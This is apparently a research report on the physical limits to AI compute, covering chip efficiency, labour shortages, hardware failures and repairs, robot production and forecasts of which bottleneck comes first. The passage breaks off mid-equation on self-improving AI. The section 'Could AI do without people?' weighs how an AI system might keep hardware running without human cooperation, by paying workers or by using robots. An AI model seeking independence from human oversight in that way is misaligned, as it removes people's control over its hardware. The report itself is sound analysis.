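Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for ordinary digital chips by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. They allowed 30 to 3,000 transistor switches for each 4-bit operation, the same number of wires, and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 V. Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Charging the wires takes most of the energy, because they get shorter as transistors shrink but still need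 about the same energy per millimetre.

At 16 bits that is about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. If efficiency keeps improving at the usual 40% a year, chips would reach a 200-fold gain around 2038. The estimate excludes analogue computing, reversible computing and designs that calculate inside the memory, so the limit applies only to today's approach.

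At 8 bits, the central estimate is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is over 20 times the brain's efficiency if the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but a quarter of the brain's efficiency if it takes 10¹⁷. Ordinary chips may therefore be able to overtake the brain in calculations per joule. The B300 needs a 14-fold efficiency gain to match the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle figure. That would take eight years if efficiency improves by 40% a year, or eleven years at 26%, the slower rate estimated from a larger set of chips.

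Neuromorphic hardware copies more of the brain's design, by placing memory beside the arithmetic circuits or running a circuit only when a signal reaches it. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Enough of these chips to match the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would draw 27 to 270 kW, at least 1,000 times the brain's power. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2.6 kW, so a version with 100 billion would draw up to about 230 kW. These artificial neurons are also much simpler than real ones.

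The gains on ordinary AI work are smaller but useful. Intel reported over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for Hala Point, about four times the B300's peak. IBM's NorthPole chip, announced in 2023, processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar technology by keeping the whole model on the chip. But NorthPole holds only about 0.2 GB, compared with 288 GB beside a B300, so a large language model would need a great many of the chips. Sending data between them would reduce some of the energy advantage.

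### What the brain proves

The human brain achieves general intelligence on 20 W, using warm, noisy material whose parts work millions of times more slowly than transistors. No law of physics therefore requires megawatts for the same abilities. A digital chip may still need more than 20 W to do the same work, because part of the brain's efficiency may come from chemistry that digital circuits can imitate only by using much more energy.

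The brain's energy efficiency does not show that engineers will match it soon. Copying the brain requires knowing how it works, and progress on much smaller nervous systems has been slow. Biologists mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Improving ordinary chips does not require this understanding, so it is a safer basis for forecasts of the next ten years.

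AI also doesn't need the brain's efficiency to compete with people. A machine that drew 10,000 times the brain's power would use 200 kW, or $16 of electricity an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. But when power is scarce, efficiency matters mainly because it determines how many machines can run at once, and a gigawatt would run only 5,000 of these.

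## The people who build and maintain the hardware

AI compute also depends on the people who wire data centres, run chip factories and replace parts that break. Employers report shortages of all these workers, but the size of the shortages is hard to judge because most estimates come from trade groups and employer surveys.

| Workforce | Size | Training | Estimated US shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
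| Construction trades | 1,500–3,000 at the peak of a large project, up to 4,000 at the biggest | Four or five years for an electrician | 349,000 workers across all construction in 2026 |
| Fab engineers and technicians | About 345,000 in the whole US chip industry in 2023 | Up to two years of college for a technician, four or more for an engineer | 67,000 unfilled jobs by 2030 |
| Data centre staff | From under 100 to over 1,000 per site | Often months, on the job | No reliable count |

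The crew sizes come from ThinkSet, the magazine of the consultancy BRG. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, published the fab figures, which include chip designers, in 2023.

### Electricians and other builders

The figure of 349,000 comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), another trade group, according to Fortune (2026). That figure covers houses, roads and offices as well as data centres. ABC expects the need to grow to 456,000 in 2027, but its forecasts change a lot. In January 2025 it put the 2026 figure at 499,000, according to the recruitment blog Classet. ThinkSet adds that an average of 481,000 US construction workers were unemployed in 2025, so the industry is mostly short of particular skills in particular places.

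Electricians are the clearest case. Their union, the IBEW, puts electrical work at 45–70% of the cost of building a data centre. Suppose that the United States adds 20 GW a year, and that each gigawatt keeps 3,000 builders busy for two years. Then

$$20 \times 2 \times 3{,}000 = 120{,}000$$

people are working on these sites at any time. If half are electricians, data centres employ about 60,000 of the country's roughly 800,000. That is a manageable share nationally, but developers crowd into a few areas, and Texas has only 71,000 electricians in all.

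Data centres attract these workers by paying about 32% more than other building work, according to figures from the recruitment platform Skillit in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. The gap is wider around Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI's partners are building a huge campus. TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians* reports that a local contractor there can pay around $20 an hour, compared with $35 at a data centre. Builders told it that homes take up to two months longer to finish.

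AI companies can easily afford higher pay. At $50 an hour, which is a guess, 3,000 people working 4,000 hours each cost $600 million, or just over 1% of Patel's $50 billion for a gigawatt. Doubling their pay would add about 1% more. But higher pay mostly moves electricians from one job to another, and increases their number only after years of training. Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences, which also moves existing workers. Meta and ABC are funding a $115 million academy to train new ones, according to Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*. Beginners may struggle on such big sites. Boyd Worsham, who runs a construction training body, says the jobs overwhelm even him after 45 years in the industry, according to AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction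 firms* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that labour shortages have delayed data centres, but it is disputed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the lack of electricians the main problem slowing the company's expansion. Oracle moved the completion of some sites from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of workers, according to Gadget Review's *Texas Data Centers Are Stealing Electricians From Homebuilders*, though Oracle disputes that account. Tom's Hardware reports that an analytics group estimated that 40% of AI data centre projects may be late, which many of the big cloud companies deny. Cloud companies have reason to play down delays and contractors to stress shortages, but labour is probably adding months to some projects, on top of the waits for transformers and grid connections.

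### Fab workers and the Arizona delay

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best-known case of a shortage of skilled workers delaying a chip plant. In July 2023 the company's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production would slip from 2024 to 2025 because Arizona had too few people who knew how to install chipmaking equipment. TSMC proposed bringing in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions objected that Americans could do the work, and the two sides settled the dispute that December.

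The fab began volume production in late 2024, the year originally planned, but TSMC had to rely on Taiwan for much of the expertise. It sent hundreds of new American engineers there for a year or more of training, and the New York Times reported in 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

The Arizona case therefore suggests that a company with many experts at home can overcome a local labour shortage within months. That may not be possible when all chipmakers expand at once. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, and each needs people who have started up a production line before. Some specialists are even scarcer, such as the Zeiss staff who make the mirrors for EUV machines.

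### Staff at a working data centre

Data centres need far fewer people once they open than during construction. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should create 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. The same article cites an analysis that found AI data centres employ 15 to 300 workers each, or one for every $33 million invested. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site costing $50 billion would employ about 1,500 people, so the range of 15 to 300 must describe much smaller sites.

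In Abilene, the main developer promised Texas only 57 permanent jobs, but that is the legal minimum for a tax break. Quartz (2026) reports that the first phase alone could bring about 100 skilled positions. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, by the Oracle executive Pitcock (2026), gives a typical figure of more than a thousand jobs per site. Some of the difference probably depends on which workers are counted, since the developer, the cloud company and outside contractors each employ their own staff.

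Even these small teams are hard to staff. Operators named hiring, equipment lead times and cutting costs as their top three challenges in Uptime Institute's *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (2025). In that year's survey, 55% said they were spending more on salaries (Uptime Institute, 2025).

### What breaks

Hardware failures are most visible in training, because all the chips work in step and one fault can stop thousands of them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 47 planned interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and 419 unexpected ones, or about one every three hours.

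*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's log for a newer job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 678 interruptions, a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, the log covers about 74 days.

| Cause | Llama 3 | Newer job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, other than the causes below | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
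| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| GPUs stopped responding to one another | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Wrong results without an error message | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Cooling and heat sensors | 6 (1%) | 3 (under 1%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Devices on the server's internal links | – | 122 (18%) |
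| Everything else | 56 (13%) | 94 (14%) |

(Meta's paper prints 30.1% for the faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35% of 419, and the causes add up to 419 only if 148 is right.)

The interruption rate has fallen by about 40% from Llama 3's 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day. HBM became the top cause even though it interrupted training slightly less often per server than before. Ordinary GPU faults fell about eightfold, which Meta credits to fixing specific problems and quickly isolating bad machines.

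Network links need checking separately because large clusters have so many. The optical transceivers at each end of a fibre convert between electrical signals and light, and they wear out. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if each link from a server to a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour. At that rate, 32,000 links would fail about 17 times a day, yet network faults stopped Meta's newer job only once every two days. Either links last much longer than five years, or the network recovers from most failures without stopping the job.

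Failure counts from different companies are hard to compare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, yet spent 97% of the time on useful training. That is one failure every three or four minutes, so ByteDance must have counted many faults that hardly disturbed training.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and everything else it needs to resume. When a machine fails, the software stops the job, swaps in a spare server, loads the latest checkpoint on every machine and repeats whatever work came after it. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a small run on 60 servers, where the team kept four spares and had hardware trouble almost every week.

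If a cluster fails every $M$ minutes on average and loses $R$ minutes each time, the share of time left for training is

$$1 - \frac{R}{M}.$$

Bigger clusters fail more often, and they take longer to restart because every GPU has to reconnect to the others. At Meta, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

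One solution splits the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model. When a machine fails, only its group restarts, and the others carry on. In tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure to three minutes and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. The effect on the model's quality was small, but it was checked with only 256 GPUs.

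The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. At the failure rate in Meta's log, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and even a 10-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training. A cluster that spans several buildings has more equipment that can fail, which could explain part of the difference between the two figures.

Software handles most restarts of a training job. During the 54 days covered by the Llama 3 log, people had to intervene significantly only three times. But the software only removes the broken machine from the job, and someone still has to find and fix the fault. The hardest faults occur when chips calculate wrongly without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

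### Repairs at a site with 500,000 accelerators

A site with 500,000 accelerators has 62,500 servers with eight accelerators each. The table converts each failure rate into faults per day. The figures based on Meta's rates include only the 78% of interruptions that Meta attributed to hardware, assuming the same share applies at 100,000 GPUs. IBM's rate comes from *ReviveMoE* (2026).

| Source of the rate | Rate | Hardware faults a day |
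|---|---|---|
| IBM's AI clusters | 2–5% of machines a month | 42–104 |
| Meta, newer job | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 112 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 3.8 | 185 |
| Meta, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 312 |

Suppose that each fault takes a technician four hours, including finding it, fetching the part and testing the repair. A full-time technician works about 1,800 hours a year, or 4.9 hours per calendar day. At 112 faults a day the site needs

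$$\frac{112 \times 4}{4.9} \approx 90\ \text{technicians}.$$

The site would need about 35 people for repairs at the lowest failure rate and about 250 at the highest. These figures include faults that a reboot would fix, but leave out fans and power supplies that fail without stopping a computing job. Liquid-cooled racks probably take longer to repair than the older servers in these logs. The site also needs people for cooling, electrical work and security, so a total of 200 to 500 seems reasonable. Planned staffing at Abilene is similar. Each building there holds 50,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, so 100 jobs for a two-building first phase is one person per 1,000 GPUs, or 500 people for 500,000 GPUs.

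### Could AI do without people?

People who doubt that AI could soon survive without humans argue that hardware fails all the time and someone has to repair it by hand. The spare parts depend on fabs, mines and transport firms that employ millions. Robots can't yet do this work, they argue, and building enough robots that can would take years. They conclude that an AI system that lost people's cooperation would lose its hardware too.

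At IBM's failure rate of 2–5% a month, half of the machines would be out of action within 13 to 34 months if nobody repaired them. The real decline would probably be slower, because some faults need only a restart and the least reliable machines would fail first. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair.

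Operators can leave failed machines idle until someone repairs them. At 112 faults a day and a month's wait for each repair, about 3,400 servers would be out of use at any time, or 5% of the site. That loss is acceptable, so repairs are not urgent. Without any repairs, though, the idle share would keep growing, and the site could run for only months or a few years.

Another reply is that so few people are needed that an AI system could pay them to do the work. A few hundred workers can run a site that costs tens of billions of dollars. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, and argues that this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This reply doesn't show that AI could do without human workers, but it is a good objection to the idea that their labour gives them control. Workers have leverage only if they know what they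 are working for and refuse together.

Modular design could also reduce the skill needed on site. If a machine could swap a whole server or rack, nobody on site would have to open it. Meta already has autonomous vehicles that move heavy racks. But someone would still have to repair the removed server or rack, or a factory would have to make a new one.

The argument is therefore strongest for the supply chain, because operators might replace a data centre's few hundred workers long before anyone could replace the workforces of TSMC, ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers.

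### Robots in data centres

Robots already do some of the easier jobs. Robot dogs costing up to $300,000 patrol some of the largest US sites, according to *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026). DEWALT and August Robotics have a robot for drilling holes in concrete floors, one of the most schedule-sensitive construction jobs according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*.

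Meta's trials come closest to real repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that Meta has been testing two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables at Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that cuts and restores power to servers, and ABB machines that reseat components at its Prometheus site in Ohio. The Watney robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which AI sites are installing in large numbers.

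One worker estimated that the robots could take over 80% of the work in some technician roles if the cable-swapping robot succeeds. Headlines gave the figure without those conditions. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

Robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple tasks, but the AI models that guide them have improved a great deal, according to Bai (2026), in *Meta prova i robot nei data center*. Operators also have a reason to want sites without people, since these could run hotter and in the dark. Hyperscale Data, a small US company, plans to put 143 humanoid robots in its Michigan data centre, at about $94,000 each. The first 30 will mostly be there to learn, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов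 в собственном ЦОД*.

### How fast robots could multiply

Even capable robots would take time to manufacture in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but they distrust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

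The tightest part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and a basic humanoid uses six, so

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000\ \text{humanoids a year},$$

even if every other buyer went without. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more, and repairing servers is the kind of work that might call for such hands. Reducers are easier to make than chips, however, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. A new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, six to nine at best, and at least two years in most Western countries.

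Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think that making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. They assume that people still run the expansion. Factories making 10 million a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate.

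Data centre repairs would need only a tiny part of that output. The world's AI chips need about 56 GW at the end of 2026, equivalent to some 66 sites of 500,000 H100s. At 90 to 250 technicians each, that is 6,000 to 17,000 people, about as many as the humanoids made in 2025. Dexterity is what keeps robots out of this job, and it could improve quickly, though today's robots barely match a toddler, according to Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*

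Replacing the people who build data centres, fabs and chipmaking machines is a far bigger task, and the number of robots does matter for it. *The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated factories could double the number of robots about once a year with current physical technology. But it assumes that AI can already do all the mental work, and the robots would first have to learn trades that take people years. On Denain and Rivière's schedule, millions of humanoids a year would arrive only around 2030. AI will therefore probably depend on human workers for new hardware into the 2030s, even if robots take over most repairs sooner.

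## Which limit comes first: forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasters have tried two ways of working out which input will run short first. Some extend the past growth of compute and assume the industry will keep finding the inputs it needs. Others estimate the future supply of each input, convert it into compute and take the smallest result as the limit.

### Extending the trend

In April 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated from the growth of past AI supercomputers and projected that the leading one in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI expected companies to be able to get the chips and the money, and named power as the likely obstacle.

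This method needs no data on factories or power stations, because past growth already reflects the shortages that the industry overcame. It fails when a previously plentiful input runs out.

The projection has held up well so far. Power in those records grew about 1.95-fold a year, so the projected 9 GW in mid-2030 implies about 0.9 GW at the end of 2026 and 2.4 GW in mid-2028. Colossus 2 already has over 1.2 GW of IT power, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have about 2.3 GW by mid-2028.

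### Epoch AI's 2024 model of each input

Epoch AI's report of August 2024 is the best-known example of the other method. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, which is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The report tested whether four inputs would allow a run of that size.

For power, it started with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Its estimate of 8 GW for one company's largest run is based on that 30 GW.

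For chips, it assumed that GPU output would grow 30–100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's, so the total compute of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Wafers didn't look like an obstacle, because the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity.

The data estimate rests on a rule of thumb that a model should see about 20 tokens for each of its weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a data set of *D* tokens supports a run of

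$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2.$$

The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion distinct tokens, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the usable data, allowing runs about ten times larger. The report left out text written by AI models, estimating that generating it would about double the cost of a training run and might not work at that scale.

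| Input | Supply in 2030 | Largest run it allows, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, and that power would run short before chips. It thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States had once added 25 GW of gas plants a year for a decade.

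### How the 2024 forecast had fared by December 2026

| What the report assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| US AI data centres reach 30 GW in 2030 | They probably passed 30 GW during 2026 |
| Campuses of 1–5 GW are likely possible by 2030 | Two sites have more than 1 GW of IT power |
| Compute in new chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| CoWoS capacity grows 60% a year, to about 87,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | Most recent estimates are 125,000 to 140,000 |
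| Wafers are not the main limit | N3 wafers are sold out |

The power estimate was far too low. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, and Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026 alone. Even if only half of the earlier chips were in the United States, the country would now be well past 30 GW. Epoch AI had deliberately relied on forecasts from utilities and independent analysts, which underestimated what AI companies would pay for.

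The report's main oversight concerned wafers. It assumed that data centre GPUs would use about 20% of all the leading-edge wafers made up to 2030, which was reasonable as an average but overlooked how much higher the share could be by the end of the period. If GPU output grew 60% a year from a 5% share while total wafer output grew 12%, both within the report's ranges, GPUs would use 21% of all the wafers made from 2024 to 2030, but over 40% of those made in 2030. If GPU output doubled every year instead, it would need more wafers in 2030 than the industry could make.

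The shortage came sooner than that calculation suggests. AI accelerators took only 10–12% of advanced wafers in 2025, close to what the report's growth rates imply. But the report pooled the 5- and 3-nanometre families and counted only GPUs, so it missed the rapid move of all kinds of AI chips to N3.

There is much less evidence on the training runs themselves. The largest known run, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That was ten times the record of a year earlier. If compute grew only threefold a year from there, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. However, developers no longer always make the next model bigger. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have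 the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI broke the pattern after it was disappointed by the very large GPT-4.5, especially at coding.

Epoch AI forecast how large a training run would be feasible, so a company that chooses a smaller one doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Its claim that power will be the first limit is about 2030 and remains open, but in 2026 chips look scarcer than power.

### Did the bottleneck really move?

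In the usual account, the bottleneck was packaging in 2023, power in 2024 and 2025, and wafers and memory in 2026, with lithography machines next. Dwarkesh Patel remarked in a March 2026 interview that it seemed to change every year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* instead reports that wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been in tight supply since 2023.

Memory replaced packaging as the tightest chip input during 2025, and N3 capacity became critical only when the new accelerators needed it.

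Power is different, because neither the mid-Atlantic grid's shortfall nor the wait for turbines has eased. Power got less attention in 2026 mainly because chips had become just as hard to get. When the estimated limits for several inputs are this close, a small error can change which one appears smallest, so a new "bottleneck" each year may reflect only a 10% revision to one estimate.

Prices are hard to use to judge which shortage is worst, because memory makers and TSMC respond to shortages differently. Memory makers have let prices rise several-fold, whereas TSMC raises prices little and mostly rations its wafers among customers. A wafer shortage therefore shows up as refused orders, which outsiders rarely see.

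### Silicon or power

The strongest statement that chips are the limit still comes from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who reported in January 2026 that cloud companies called silicon, not power, the bottleneck. He said TSMC had also looked into turbines, nuclear plants, server racks and cooling, and found them "so far, so good" (quoted in Stratechery).

He had repeated the check by October, when he said that TSMC had sent teams to the United States to inspect data centre construction and power supply and that cloud companies were ready, according to *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN. He added that the gap between AI demand and supply was still large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

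Wei has good reason to doubt customers who want more wafers, because TSMC would lose money if it built fabs for chips that customers had no electricity to run. His evidence is therefore strong for the biggest cloud companies, which planned earliest, but much weaker for smaller firms that need a grid connection now.

A Stanford course page compares yearly growth rates and identifies energy as the input that limits AI compute. It gives 15% for energy capacity, 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for networks and 45% for chip production, compared with 310% for compute demand. These figures don't establish a shortage, because the slowest-growing input runs out first only if all inputs start equally scarce. AI can also take electricity from other uses, and power for AI has been growing about 90% a year, far faster than energy capacity.

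Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues make a better case that power will be the first limit. They forecast that spare US power capacity will run out by 2027, and they compare supply with what data centres need. Their forecast and Wei's account can both be right, because a company that secured power years ago may lack chips while a rival with chips waits for a substation.

The rent for older chips is a rough test of whether chips or power is the tighter limit. If chips were plentiful and power scarce, data centre owners would replace their H100s with Blackwells, which do more work per watt, and H100 rents would fall. On Patel's figures, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, yet by March 2026 some AI labs were signing two- and three-year deals at up to $2.40. Patel also reported that Google was installing Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough of its own TPUs to fill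 its data centres.

Some evidence points the other way. Patel said that building delays had made several cloud companies miss their targets, and the brokerage BNK thinks they bought memory for sites that weren't ready. Overall, silicon seems to have been the main limit on AI in 2026. Power has limited particular sites and could become the wider limit in the United States from 2027.

### Money as a limit

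The silicon shortage is partly the result of financial decisions. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies began to spend heavily on AI. Almost all of a foundry's costs are fixed, so an unused fab loses money quickly, and Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. He expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028–29.

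Stratechery argues that TSMC has passed its risk to its customers, who lose revenue when they can't get chips, and that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest faster. TSMC has since raised its planned investment for 2026 to about 50% more than it spent in 2025, without much competition. That is still less than the roughly 70% growth in spending at the big cloud companies.

Those companies can't keep up 70% growth for long either. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total spending on AI chips and data centres would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. At 70% growth a year, that spending would reach about $8 trillion in 2030. Quadrupling compute each year would cost even more. Chips do about 30% more work per dollar each year, so spending on them would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would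 pass $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

The leading AI companies can postpone the problem by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% in five. They would then have to slow to the industry's pace.

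OpenAI has already met a financial limit. In the second half of 2025 investors doubted that it could pay for the computing deals it had signed, and shares in its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell. According to Patel, for about four months suppliers were unwilling to sign new deals with OpenAI. Their objections disappeared after it raised $110 billion, so the limit lasted only months, far less time than it takes to build a fab.

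Investors became nervous again in autumn 2026, when the five largest cloud spenders were on course to invest more than their operations brought in and would need to borrow or use savings. TSMC announced record profits on 15 October, but its US-traded shares fell more than 4% that morning. *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (The Straits Times, from AFP, 2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, who warned that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending because of funding costs or a slower pace of model development. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web. Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise money for future orders, even though existing orders stand.

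How long investors keep paying depends on demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs in large racks at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, at 500 million tokens a second for the very long requests that agents make and 20 billion for short ones. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grew 3.4-fold. At those rates the ratio of demand to capacity roughly triples each year, so even a fivefold surplus would be gone in about eighteen months.

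The analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, called the shortage transitory. He noted that a trillion dollars or more of data centres is on the way and that one use, software development, drove the crunch of early 2026. He is right that demand came from a narrow source. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its token counts mix cheap small models with expensive large ones. But the shortage could still last if other profitable uses follow before the new data centres open. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so at least one seller was earning enough to justify more capacity.

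### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate. It uses a measure called the time horizon, from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

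Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on effective compute, the training compute multiplied by *A*, a measure of how efficient the algorithms are. Algorithms in turn improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* sets how much extra experiments help. If compute grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into steady growth at *λ/β* times that rate. Training and experiments both need compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves the rate and would stretch the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

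As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at nearly the same rate in both families, and one shared slope explained about 91% of the variation. The rise levelled off somewhat in the largest models, partly because Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same data. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

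When the forecast used OpenAI's own spending projection, under which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028, the date when models could complete a one-month task half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. The date for success 80% of the time moved seven years later. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period. If compute growth drops to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2031, and one due in 2030 arrives in 2034.

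Progress since then has been much faster than the model predicts. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. If that relationship held, research compute would have to grow about tenfold a year to explain the new pace. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. With better chips, that would mean perhaps four- or fivefold growth in compute.

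Either algorithms are improving faster for the same compute, or something besides compute is now driving the research. Either would reduce the effect of a slowdown, although neither shows that compute no longer matters. Compute would also keep growing for years after spending levelled off, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly around 2029.

### Would scarce compute hold back AI that improves itself?

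Whitfill and colleagues' main model counts compute as the only input to research. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new chips. Their appendix adds research labour *L*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-\alpha} L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where *α* is the importance of labour relative to experiments. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A* and

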